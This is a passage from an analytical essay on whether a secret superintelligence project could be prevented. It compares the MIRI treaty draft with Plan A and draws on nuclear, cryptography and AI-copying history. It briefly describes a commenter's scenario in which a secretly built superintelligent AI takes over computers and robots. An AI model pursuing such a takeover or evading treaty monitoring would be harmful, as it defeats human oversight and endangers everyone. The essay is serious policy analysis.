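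Discovery also has to prompt others to act. With a 20% chance of an attempt and a 17% chance of finishing undetected, the actor's chance of success is 3.4% if others stop every project they find. It is about 7.5% if a quarter of the discovered projects still finish, and 20% if nobody ever acts, the same as without inspectors. The chances of an attempt, discovery and a response also affect one another, because a government that expects discovery, and expects its rivals to act on it, has less reason to start.

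### The MIRI agreement

Scher, Abecassis and their co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Their draft would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers have solved the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue what people want. The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first Executive Council. They would use security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure to persuade other states to join, and sanctions if those failed.

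The draft limits training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Inspectors can't count operations on chips they haven't located, so coalition governments would track down existing chips and follow new ones from the factory. They would combine sales records and compulsory reports with intelligence, data on electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Clusters with more than the computing power of 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in monitored facilities, while smaller clusters could stay where they are.

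A rough calculation shows how the chip limit supports the training limit. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations per second at a precision commonly used in training, and a well-run cluster might achieve half of that. At that rate, sixteen H100s would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But they would reach 10²² FLOP in about two weeks, so someone with a legal cluster could do a run that required approval without an inspector ever having visited.

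At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the monitored chips to check whether operators were training new models or only running existing ones. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might do some of this checking and reduce the number of inspections.

Limits on chips would not be enough by themselves, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run small enough to need no approval could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today. If this continued, home computers would eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

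Scher and colleagues want to ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or undermines the verification methods, a step they call "normally a bad idea" but necessary here. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough for governments to track through interviews, intelligence and whistleblower programmes. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only known methods, because an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research. Tracking researchers will matter less once AI systems can do much of the research. Scher and colleagues warn that governments would by then have to control how people run models as well as how they train them.

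The MIRI plan tries to deny a secret project what it needs. The project would have to assemble tracked chips and recruit people who are being watched. If another country found it, diplomacy and sanctions would follow, then other means of disruption if necessary. The drafters think that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist in 2025, and they want to act before governments build any. They don't promise that this will work, and they write that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that a hidden project succeeds against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

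Americans would object first to losing their lead. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement gives it up, but they think racing is more dangerous. They also think the lead is short. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, somebody else would catch up with them in perhaps a couple of years.

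Another objection is that the agreement would help authoritarian governments. The drafters accept that officials could abuse the power to centralise chips and track researchers, and they propose narrow legal authority and shared control. They also argue that superintelligence built by a private company might leave between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology. That reply may persuade readers who expect superintelligence soon. Someone who thinks it is far off or impossible will object that the agreement imposes real monitoring to protect against a speculative danger.

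Some critics think the plan is too lenient, because any country that left it would still own its chips and could start training quickly. If the coalition scrapped the chips and the factories, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. The plan would keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and it relies on strong verification and a willingness to act quickly. Its drafters admit that neither government is ready to sign such an agreement, and they propose reaching it in stages, starting with transparency.

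### Plan A: keep the open projects ahead

In July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors recommended a "verified slowdown" in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario that sets out a policy they call Plan A. In the scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They don't predict that this will happen.

Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, explains its design in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where each side can send auditors. Alexander thinks the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of a podcast about the plan, put its initial cost at a few billion dollars, plus 0.1% to 1%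 on the cost of each new data centre. Each country would keep regulating its own companies while the others checked what they were doing.

Companies would then resume training under a ceiling on AI capabilities that both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would pause, with AI at about the level of the most brilliant humans. They would keep those systems in secure data centres and have them work on alignment and other problems before anyone went further.

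Companies would have to make research public, including their code and experiments. This would let outsiders check the work. The authors argue that it should also discourage spending on better algorithms, because competitors could copy them at once. But openness would help cheaters too. The authors roughly guess that about two-thirds of progress in algorithms would leak to hidden projects, compared with about one-seventh if the researchers worked in sealed sites. They accept this because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects.

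That choice makes sense only because of how they expect to defeat a secret project. They think the governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and they assume that a cheater has hidden the rest and is using them for the most dangerous work it can. Since algorithms leak, the open projects would improve mainly by adding chips, which a hidden project can't easily copy. They estimate that the hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. By then, the parties should have got what they wanted from the deal.

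The 98.5% may be hard to reach. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, and its median estimate was equal to about a third of China's compute.

Alexander gives further reasons for not stopping altogether. Arms-control deals tend to break down, and he notes that the last major nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026. Like the MIRI drafters, he worries that dangerous training will need less and less hardware, until nobody could verify an agreement between governments that distrust each other.

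The MIRI drafters and the AI Futures Project thus make opposite bets about a hidden project. MIRI would halt the open projects, so a hidden one that kept working could eventually overtake them. In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of Plan A's authors argued that a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage under Plan A but might be decisive in a world that had destroyed its chip industry. A commenter who preferred to destroy the industry replied that, under Plan A, a secretly built AI that was smarter than any other could take over part of a vast stock of computers and robots. Without that stock, it would have to build factories, which others could see and bomb. The commenter also expected most hidden chips to fail after about five years, and gave espionage a better than 70% chance of finding the project.

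Both arguments seem sound, but they address different dangers. Plan A is safer if the main danger is a hidden project slowly overtaking everyone, and dismantling the industry is safer if the danger is a sudden breakthrough that needs existing machines to do damage.

### Would both sides sign Plan A?

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A attracts China by giving it access to American algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and a place near the frontier. Washington would probably reject those terms. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment, however well inspectors could verify it.

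A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, raises the opposite doubt about China. It puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and much else. A confident, rising country may not believe it needs one of the most invasive agreements in history to avoid ruin. One of Plan A's authors replied that whichever country is falling behind has more reason to want a deal, so the United States would want one more if China caught up.

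This reply explains why one side would be interested at any given time, but both have to be interested at once, and for that the plan depends on a shared fear of losing control of AI. In the discussion below the announcement, one commenter doubted that fear would be enough, because each country could still gain power by secretly building something stronger than the treaty allowed. The commenter argued that if countries were more afraid, they would agree on a lower ceiling and then break that one. This is the case in which building alone scores 12. Another participant answered that countries sometimes keep their commitments out of honour, even when they would gain by breaking them. This is sometimes true, but Plan A is supposed to work without trust, so its defence has to rest on the claim that a cheater with 1.5% of the chips would gain too little for cheating to be worthwhile.

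*Is it Actually a Deal?* also argues that the plan omits the main thing an agreement should provide, a way to settle disputes. Each country could destroy much of the other's computing capacity, but would lose its own as a result. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company makes a promising discovery that American regulators consider dangerous, and the American president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten each other and yell until they agree to ban it. The critic doubts that either government would put its economy at its rival's mercy on those terms. Nuclear deterrence benefits from radar that detects missile launches, whereas the warning of dangerous AI might come from a panel of experts who disagree. The author who replied said that the team had debated how much structure to include, would welcome a better procedure, and still thought that public research and mutual vulnerability would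 be better than no deal.

The critic's other main worry is surveillance. Plan A would let governments inspect much of what passes through AI systems, in a future where people use those systems for nearly everything. Companies could promise not to keep any user data, but only on weaker models. The strongest version of that promise could cover only 100,000 H100e worldwide, while up to 100 billion H100e could run without any such promise. Plan A would also ban new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately, if they were more advanced than existing ones.

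The author replied that surveillance would probably be worse without the deal, because fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would know less about how they used it. Plan A could also work with a much larger private share and without the ban on open weights, the author said, although terrorists would then probably use open models to engineer pandemics eventually. The critic's other objection is harder to answer. Each government could punish the other for leaving the agreement on chips, but the plan has no comparable penalty for a government that keeps the monitoring equipment and drops the privacy rules.

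## How much does knowing that something is possible give away?

Plan A, the MIRI agreement and step 2 of the inevitability argument all depend on guesses about how fast knowledge would reach a hidden project. Step 2 says that once people learn a technology is possible, many of them can work out how to make it.

Knowing that a technology is possible can help a second builder in two ways. A government that knows a weapon works can fund one without fearing that it is physically impossible, and an engineer who is stuck knows that the problem has a solution. Neither learns what the solution is. There have been many second builders, but nearly all of them had also learned something about the method, so it takes some care to work out how much the knowledge of feasibility helped on its own.

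### How often people invent the same thing

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions that several people made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place. In a passage that Kelly (2010) quotes in *Convergence*, they noted that at least six men claimed to have independently applied electricity to the railway. Given railways and electric motors, they asked, "is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

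The sociologist Robert Merton wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. An announcement that something works draws that attention, even if it provides no new tools.

A list of simultaneous discoveries can't show how common they are, because nobody has listed the ideas that only one person had. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy looked for studies that could give a rate. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to their current project. If respondents were on average halfway through their projects, the chance of being beaten to any given project was about 2.5%. A census of protein structures found that separate teams had worked on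 2.9% of them at the same time. For American patents, the rate of simultaneous invention was at most about 0.02%.

If the chance that someone else publishes an idea is 2% to 3% a year, the chance that nobody does so within twenty years is 54% to 67%, so most ideas would go at least that long without a second discoverer. But scientists crowd into problems they expect to matter, and the most popular group of proteins drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical one. Clancy calculates that at 10% a year, which may be closer to the true rate for important ideas, the chance that nobody makes the discovery within twenty years falls to 12%.

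In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, found still more duplication among famous inventions. He reviewed about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970. For 105 of them, somebody else had made a serious attempt or at least described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. For 72, or 38%, somebody else had succeeded or come close.

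The higher rates are more relevant here, since governments rarely ban a technology unless they can see that it will be important. Still, these inventors mostly worked in the open and read the same journals, and some were less independent than they looked. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both found ways to vulcanize rubber, but Potter notes that Hancock apparently began only after getting a sample of Goodyear's rubber and working backwards from it.

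When politics separates scientists, their work diverges. Clancy describes research finding that papers from the two sides grew less alike during the First World War. In the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole fields that Americans barely studied. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis spent twenty years stuck on a problem, asking everyone in the country who might know the answer, before learning that Soviet researchers had studied such questions extensively. A secret laboratory has an advantage over both sides, because it can usually read what outsiders publish while telling them nothing.

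### A secret method that academics found anyway

Public-key cryptography lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, explains in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that in the 1960s everyone there, including him, thought this was impossible, so nobody looked for a way to do it. Then he read a wartime Bell Telephone report about a scheme for secure speech in which the recipient added noise to the line and subtracted it afterwards. The scheme was impractical, but it needed no shared key. One night he wondered whether ordinary encryption could also work without one, and it took him only a few minutes to prove that in principle it could.

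He circulated the proof inside the agency in January 1970. He was weak in number theory, so he left it to others to find a practical method, which might not exist. Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found a second two months later.

GCHQ published none of this. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed the same idea in the United States, and in 1977 three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published essentially Cocks's method. According to *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, Diffie and Hellman knew nothing of the British work, which GCHQ did not disclose until 1997. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepts that the agency developed the idea in parallel.

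Nobody at GCHQ had asked how to do nonsecret encryption before learning that it was possible, and colleagues then found a way in under four years. The academics took about as long to catch up with Cocks, without being told that a solution existed. They also came up with digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message. Schneier points out in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that these had not occurred to the GCHQ team.

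Concealment therefore achieved very little. But a few clever people could complete this technology with pencil and paper, which makes it a favourable case for the view that covert development is inevitable.

### The silence in the physics journals

German chemists published the discovery of nuclear fission in January 1939. Within weeks, Szilard asked physicists abroad not to publish experiments related to a chain reaction. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and published that spring, and the Americans who had held back their results then published too.

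A second attempt went better. In 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send him papers on fission so that a committee could decide which to delay. American physicists soon mostly stopped publishing on the subject. This protected some useful design knowledge, but it also left a gap in the journals that anyone who followed the field could see.

Early in 1942, Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, searched the foreign journals in a university library in Voronezh for responses to a discovery about fission he had helped make in 1940. He found none, and he noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb in secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to say so.

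Flyorov's letter probably mattered less than the story suggests, because Soviet spies in Britain had already reported on bomb research there. His inference was sound, though, and anyone who suddenly stops publication in a field risks leading others to infer the same thing. Flyorov had learned only that the Americans thought a bomb might be possible. Nobody yet knew that it was, and the Soviet project that began in 1943 was small.

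### What the spies saved

Soviet leaders put far more effort into the bomb once they knew it worked. Marshal Georgy Zhukov recalled that Stalin decided to speed up the project as soon as he heard of the first American test in July 1945. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a committee under Lavrenty Beria, his secret police chief, and gave it first claim on the country's resources.

By then the Soviets knew much more than that a bomb was possible. The Smyth Report, the official American history released that August, served them as a checklist of problems to solve and a textbook for thousands of engineers new to the field. Their spies had supplied about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two physicists at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, had separately passed on the design of one of the American bombs. Soviet officials expected to be shot if the first test failed, and having two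 sources reassured them that the design was not an American trick.

The first Soviet atomic test succeeded on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. On 20 September, three weeks after the test, a CIA memorandum still gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable.

Historians disagree about how much time espionage saved:

- David Holloway, who wrote the standard history of the Soviet project, thinks the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without it, a saving of two or three years.
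- Michael Gordin doubts that it saved any time at all, because Soviet scientists checked the stolen data so laboriously. He agrees that it spared them a great deal of uncertainty.
- A veteran of wartime Los Alamos, writing for the Hoover Institution, thought that Fuchs and others sped up Soviet research "maybe by three years, maybe by twenty years."

Holloway's estimate is a judgment rather than a calculation, but it is the best informed of the three, and it changes which 1945 forecast looks more accurate. The Atomic Scientists of Chicago had predicted that other countries would need two to five years to build a bomb, and the Soviets took four. Holloway estimates that they would have taken six or seven without espionage, which fits Brodie's forecast of five to ten years but is longer than the scientists predicted. So the speed of the Soviet project, which people cite to show how little secrecy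 can achieve, was partly due to stolen information.

Even with stolen documents, the Soviets still had most of the work to do. The historian of science Michael Dennis notes in *The Less Apparent Component* that they had to create an entire nuclear industry, which took them slightly longer than the Manhattan Project. They also had to work out for themselves many practices that the Americans had already developed.

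### A week at Farm Hall

In the summer of 1945 the British held ten German physicists at Farm Hall, a country house in England, and secretly recorded their conversations. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* recounts that the prisoners stayed for six months and that the transcripts remained secret until 1992. Several of the physicists had worked on the German uranium project, including its leading scientist, Werner Heisenberg. They heard the news of Hiroshima on 6 August, so the recordings are something like a natural experiment that shows what an expert who had not solved a problem did once he learned that others had.

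In *Bomb Apologetics*, Bernstein and Cassidy trace Heisenberg's thinking through the week. When the news came at dinner, he suggested that some American amateur had made a false claim. "I still don't believe a word about the bomb," he said, though he admitted he might be wrong. He was confused about how much material a bomb would need, and Otto Hahn, the discoverer of fission, reminded him that he used to give a much smaller figure. Late that evening he told Hahn he had never worked it out, because he had never believed anyone could obtain the pure material. He then tried a calculation but got both the arithmetic and the approach wrong. On 14 August he gave his colleagues a lecture outlining a proper calculation.

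This looks like strong evidence for step 2. In eight days without a laboratory, a man who had worked on uranium for years got much further with a central question than he had during the war.

But he had learned much more than the bare fact. The prisoners listened to the official announcement on the BBC at nine that evening. They already knew the power of the explosion, and they then discussed figures for the size of the American workforce. The next morning they read the newspapers eagerly. They could also help each other, and Paul Harteck, a chemist and one of the project's most effective members, had suggested useful ideas within minutes of hearing the news.

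Bernstein and Cassidy see no convincing evidence that Heisenberg had done the calculation during the war, and they call it absurd to argue, as some people have, that he understood the bomb all along and kept quiet. In Gottstein's kinder account, Heisenberg had established that a bomb was possible in principle, judged that it would take too much industry and too many years to finish during the war, and refrained from calculating a precise figure. In both accounts, he thought a German bomb was out of reach and so did not do the calculation.

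News of success changes that judgment. Suppose a government values a weapon at ten times the cost of the programme. If its physicists put the chance of finishing in time at 5%, the expected return is half the cost, and the government should decline. If they raise that estimate to 50%, the expected return is five times the cost. The German and American governments had much the same published physics in 1941. Roosevelt gave the project his initial approval that October, and according to Dennis, the Germans decided against a Manhattan Project of their own at roughly the same time.

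The result of the eight days was an outline for a lecture. On the first evening, another prisoner, Karl Wirtz, guessed how the Americans had separated their uranium. He said Germany had put one man on that method, while the Americans might have had ten thousand.

### Five countries and the hydrogen bomb

Hydrogen bombs, which can be hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, offer a larger sample. Five countries are known to have developed them, and the last four knew that another country had succeeded. The table lists the date of each country's first successful test of a full-scale design.

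| Country | First fission test | First hydrogen bomb test | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7 years 4 months |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6 years 3 months |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5 years 1 month |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8 years 6 months |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2 years 8 months |

The Americans spent much of their seven years not knowing whether a hydrogen bomb was possible. Wellerstein, in *From classified to commonplace*, describes how the physicist Edward Teller pursued the idea for nearly a decade and found that none of his early schemes would work. Early in 1951, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam made a suggestion that Teller turned into the first workable proposal, which the Americans tested the following year.

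If not knowing that a hydrogen bomb was possible had been the main obstacle, the four countries that followed the United States should all have built one faster. Three did, but France took longer, even though it knew from the start that one was possible. The French government gave the project little priority for years. When China succeeded first, according to Wellerstein, French officials felt they had to test one soon, and de Gaulle complained that France might be the only nuclear power without one. France tested its bomb fourteen months after China.

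The intervals are a rough measure. Chinese physicists began studying hydrogen bombs several years before their country's first fission test, so the table understates how long they worked on the problem. Britain decided to build a hydrogen bomb only in 1954 and needed little more than three years from then. In 1953 the Soviet Union tested a less powerful kind of bomb that used some fusion, and counting that test would cut its interval to four years.

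No one can be sure, either, that the five countries worked independently. Fuchs gave the Soviets an early American scheme in 1948, but it was not the one that worked, and historians still argue about whether it helped. British scientists studied the fallout from other countries' tests and may have learned from it. French participants have said that a British official told them in 1967 which of their own ideas was right. Two former American weapons scientists, Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, have suggested that Fuchs helped Chinese physicists with nuclear weapons after his release from prison. Chinese accounts, however, credit the physicist Yu Min and his group with finding the method themselves in 1965.

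A hint like the French one contains almost no technical information, but it would be very valuable to a team with several candidate ideas, which could then stop working on all but one. It falls somewhere between feasibility knowledge and design knowledge, and it would leave hardly any trace for historians to find.

By 1979 outsiders could work out the general idea of the hydrogen bomb. After two years of reading public sources and talking to scientists, an American journalist named Howard Morland wrote an account of the secret, and a magazine published it after the government tried and failed to stop it in court. For the rest of the Cold War, no other country built hydrogen bombs, with the possible exception of Israel. Wellerstein concludes that information had not been the obstacle. Anyone who wanted a hydrogen bomb still needed experience with fission weapons and a large nuclear industry.

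### Three physicists and a library

In 1964, American officials tried to measure how close a newcomer could get to a nuclear weapon using public knowledge. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) describes the Nth Country Experiment, named for the unknown next country to get the bomb. The Livermore laboratory in California chose three young physicists because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, and asked them to design one from unclassified sources. When the physicists wanted to run a test, they could describe it in writing, and experienced weapons designers they never met would calculate the result and send it back.

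They submitted a design in 1967, after three years of part-time work. Officials had them lecture about it at government laboratories before a weapons designer told them the design would have produced an explosion on the scale of Hiroshima. One of the three later said their big advantage over the Manhattan Project was that "we knew it could work."

The experiment shows that a few good physicists could get from the open literature to a credible design. It doesn't isolate the effect of knowing that a bomb was possible, because by 1964 two decades of nuclear science had been published, much of it released under an American programme to promote civilian nuclear power. The team also got quick, reliable answers from unseen designers who had built bombs, which a small country would lack. And the physicists didn't have to produce the plutonium or enriched uranium, which Nautilus identifies as the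 real limit, turn a drawing into parts that fitted together, or test whether the judges were right about the design.

Livermore itself had already shown how much can go wrong at that stage. It opened in 1952 as a second American weapons laboratory, with access to everything Los Alamos had written down. Its first two tests failed, partly because the newcomers wanted to try unfamiliar designs and materials. One explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing, and Dennis reports that observers from Los Alamos recorded the Livermore team trying to pull the tower down with a jeep. The newcomers were capable people in the same country with the same documents, but they still had to learn by doing.

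### Whether documents are enough

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used the history of weapons programmes, including failures like these, and designers' recollections to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to making a bomb. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, they wrote, nuclear weapons would in an important though qualified sense have been uninvented. A country that wanted them again could not simply copy the old ones and would have to do something like reinvent them.

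There is good evidence that such skill is scarce. It took American laboratories about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer, and Dennis estimates that only fifty people were at that level even at the height of the Cold War. If press reports are right, in 1982 China gave Pakistan blueprints for a bomb and enough enriched uranium for two, but this seems to have done little to speed up Pakistan's own programme.

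Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, describes Iranian engineers who had the information and materials they needed to build centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Many of the machines destroyed themselves because of a small lapse in how technicians handled the parts. The engineers eventually found the problem by trial and error, losing a number of machines and probably some weeks of work.

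R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer who has studied the spread of centrifuges, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same machines. Captured German and Austrian specialists helped develop a practical design in a Soviet programme. One of them, Gernot Zippe, later worked in the United States, where he wrote a 1960 report that entered the public domain. Kemp studied nine countries that were not known to be seeking nuclear weapons when they took up the technology but became capable of making them. Australia's programme began with two people and had no more than six researchers in its first three years. Kemp concludes that public information and basic technology were enough to build centrifuges, and that neither secrecy nor export controls can reliably prevent countries from doing so.

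Both sides can be largely right, partly because they studied different tasks. Designing a bomb requires experience that few people have ever had. A simple centrifuge mainly requires skills that good mechanical engineers already have, so a team could combine a public report with tacit knowledge from ordinary industry. How much tacit knowledge a task requires also changes over time. Dennis gives the example of PCR, the standard method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine.

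Kemp's evidence calls for caution because all nine of his countries succeeded. Successes alone can show that public information was enough for some teams, but not what share of all teams would manage with it or how long they would take. Dennis takes a middle position. He thinks a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a secret programme but will make it fail more often early on, cost more and take longer.

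The delay matters more to a covert project than to an open one, because each extra year gives others another chance to find it. Carrigan adds that people with the right experience can help keep a programme secret, because they need fewer experiments and less material. A state that hides its work therefore has a strong reason to acquire such people. States have usually done this by sending their own scientists to train in foreign laboratories, and successful programmes have almost never recruited foreigners for significant work. Other governments can therefore monitor where scientists train, as well as tracking uranium.

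### How fast rivals copied reasoning models

AI developers recently went through a similar sequence in months. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. The company hid most of this reasoning from users and did not publish its method. But it said it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. It also said that results kept improving with more training and more time spent on each answer.

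The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks after o1 appeared. Alibaba followed within days and Google in December. On 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1, DeepSeek released its full model, R1, with a paper on its training and weights that anyone could download.

Believers in inevitability can fairly point out that no weapons programme ever spread nearly this fast, but the followers had several advantages. OpenAI had told them that the approach worked and roughly what kind it was, much as the British official is supposed to have told the French. Anyone could question the model and study its answers. DeepSeek also had an experienced team and a strong model to start from, which it had trained on about 2,000 Nvidia chips. Few groups could have used the same hint so quickly.

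Followers typically lag by more than four months, but the lag is still short. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four months to fourteen. The MIRI drafters guessed six months, and a critic of Plan A suggested eight. All these figures compare released models. A company may keep its best model to itself for months, so the lag between what two companies can actually do may be quite different.

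It is hard to say how much of this speed came from independent rediscovery. DeepSeek had published a method of reinforcement learning for mathematics in February 2024, seven months before o1, so it was already working in that direction. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a kind of copying called distillation. DeepSeek later denied doing this deliberately, but acknowledged that the web pages it trained on included answers written by OpenAI's models. Researchers also change jobs and talk to each other. Each of these routes leads to the same observable result, a rival model with similar scores a few months later, and one company may have used all of them.

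An agreement would affect copying and independent work differently. If the leading companies stopped releasing stronger models, a hidden project could not distil those models or try them out to confirm that a new approach worked. Its lag would then get much longer if it had kept up mostly by copying, but would hardly change if it had relied on independent work. Under Plan A, however, the open projects would go on publishing, so a hidden project could keep learning from them.

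Strictly speaking, nobody knows that superintelligence is possible, because nobody has built it. An agreement reached before anyone does would prevent a demonstration like the one that made Stalin speed up his bomb project in 1945. How much that would slow a hidden project depends on how confident its backers already were that superintelligence is possible. Ordinary AI progress may have persuaded some governments that it is, and they would not need to wait for proof.

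## Do those who could build it always try?

A government may be certain that it could build a weapon and still decide not to. Step 3 of the inevitability argument is that at least one of those able to build a technology will want to build it. Nuclear weapons are a good test of this step, because many countries have been able to build them for decades and historians have worked out what most of those countries did with that ability.

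### Thirty-one countries

*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) counts 31 countries that have at least explored a nuclear weapons programme since the late 1930s. Seventeen launched one (the paper's co-publisher puts the number at sixteen), and ten, or about a third of the 31, acquired weapons they could deliver.

Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, looked for countries with the latent capability to build nuclear weapons between 1939 and 2012. They also found 31, though not the same 31 that had considered the bomb. They concluded that the capacity to build nuclear weapons is far more common than the weapons themselves. Civilian reactors don't seem to create a desire for the bomb either. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue weapons.

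Ten of the seventeen countries that launched a nuclear weapons programme succeeded. The number of nuclear powers has therefore stayed low mainly because few countries made a serious attempt, and much less because those that did gave up or failed. Some attempts may have ended early without leaving a trace, in which case the true success rate is lower.

### Kennedy's forecast

Few people expected so little interest. The Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003) reprints John F. Kennedy's remark, as a presidential candidate, that there were indications that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964. There were five. In *The President's News Conference* (1963), Kennedy said he feared ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, then spoke of a president in the 1970s facing "15 or 20 or 25 nations" with the bomb. By 1975 there were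 six or seven, depending on whether one counts India, which had tested a device but did not yet have a usable weapon. Today there are nine, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

Kennedy's forecast was conditional, though people often quote it as a simple mistake. When a reporter asked whether he still hoped for a ban on nuclear tests, he described what might happen "unless we are successful". A partial test ban followed that summer, and in 1968 governments signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which members without nuclear weapons promise not to get them and accept inspection. The forecast may have been roughly right about a world without those agreements, but there is no way to test this.

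The Defense Department had made a more modest forecast a month earlier. It expected eight more nuclear powers, for a total of twelve, according to *The Next Fifty Years of Nuclear Proliferation* (Squassoni, 2021). The department thought other countries might hold back because of cost, a lack of military need, legal restrictions, moral pressure or the reaction abroad, or because they hoped the weapons would not spread.

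### Sweden stops short

Most of those reasons appear in the Swedish case, which Jonter (2019) describes in *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb*. A few weeks after Hiroshima, Sweden's military leaders asked the national defence research agency for a report on the new weapon. The country had uranium and good scientists. It designed its civilian reactors to run on natural uranium, so that they could supply plutonium for bombs without American fuel. By 1955 the agency had concluded that Sweden could make a bomb if it had the plutonium, and its scientists planned for 100 tactical weapons.

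Sweden's prime minister, Tage Erlander, at first favoured building nuclear weapons. But his Social Democratic Party was split, with its women's federation firmly against, so he kept postponing the decision. In 1958 parliament funded "protection" research, which was supposed to be about surviving a nuclear attack. The defence research agency used it as cover to keep studying weapon designs and costs.

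While the politicians waited, public support for a bomb fell. In 1957, 40% of Swedes wanted one and 36% were against it. By 1965, 17% wanted one and 69% were against it. The army and navy feared that the air force would get most of the nuclear money, and the air force also had to pay for a new fighter aircraft. The United States opposed a Swedish bomb and had leverage because Sweden relied on it for missile technology. It also cut the price of enriched uranium, which buyers had to promise not to use for weapons, and this made Sweden's own type of reactor look expensive. Swedish officers came to believe that the American nuclear umbrella covered them, although there is no evidence that the United States ever told them so.

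Erlander decided by 1961 that the bomb would make Sweden less safe. Sweden signed the NPT in August 1968, when it still had neither a plant to extract plutonium nor a supply of heavy water for the reactors.

Jonter thinks Sweden would probably not have reversed course without Erlander's skill. He also concludes that a slow, technically difficult programme in an open democracy gives opponents time to organise. Secrecy removes this check, because people can't campaign against a programme they don't know about.

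Such a decision may not be permanent. A SIPRI researcher told the broadcaster DW in 2026 that nuclear policy in Sweden and Finland had changed drastically since Russia invaded Ukraine and the two Nordic countries joined NATO.

### South Africa dismantles its bombs

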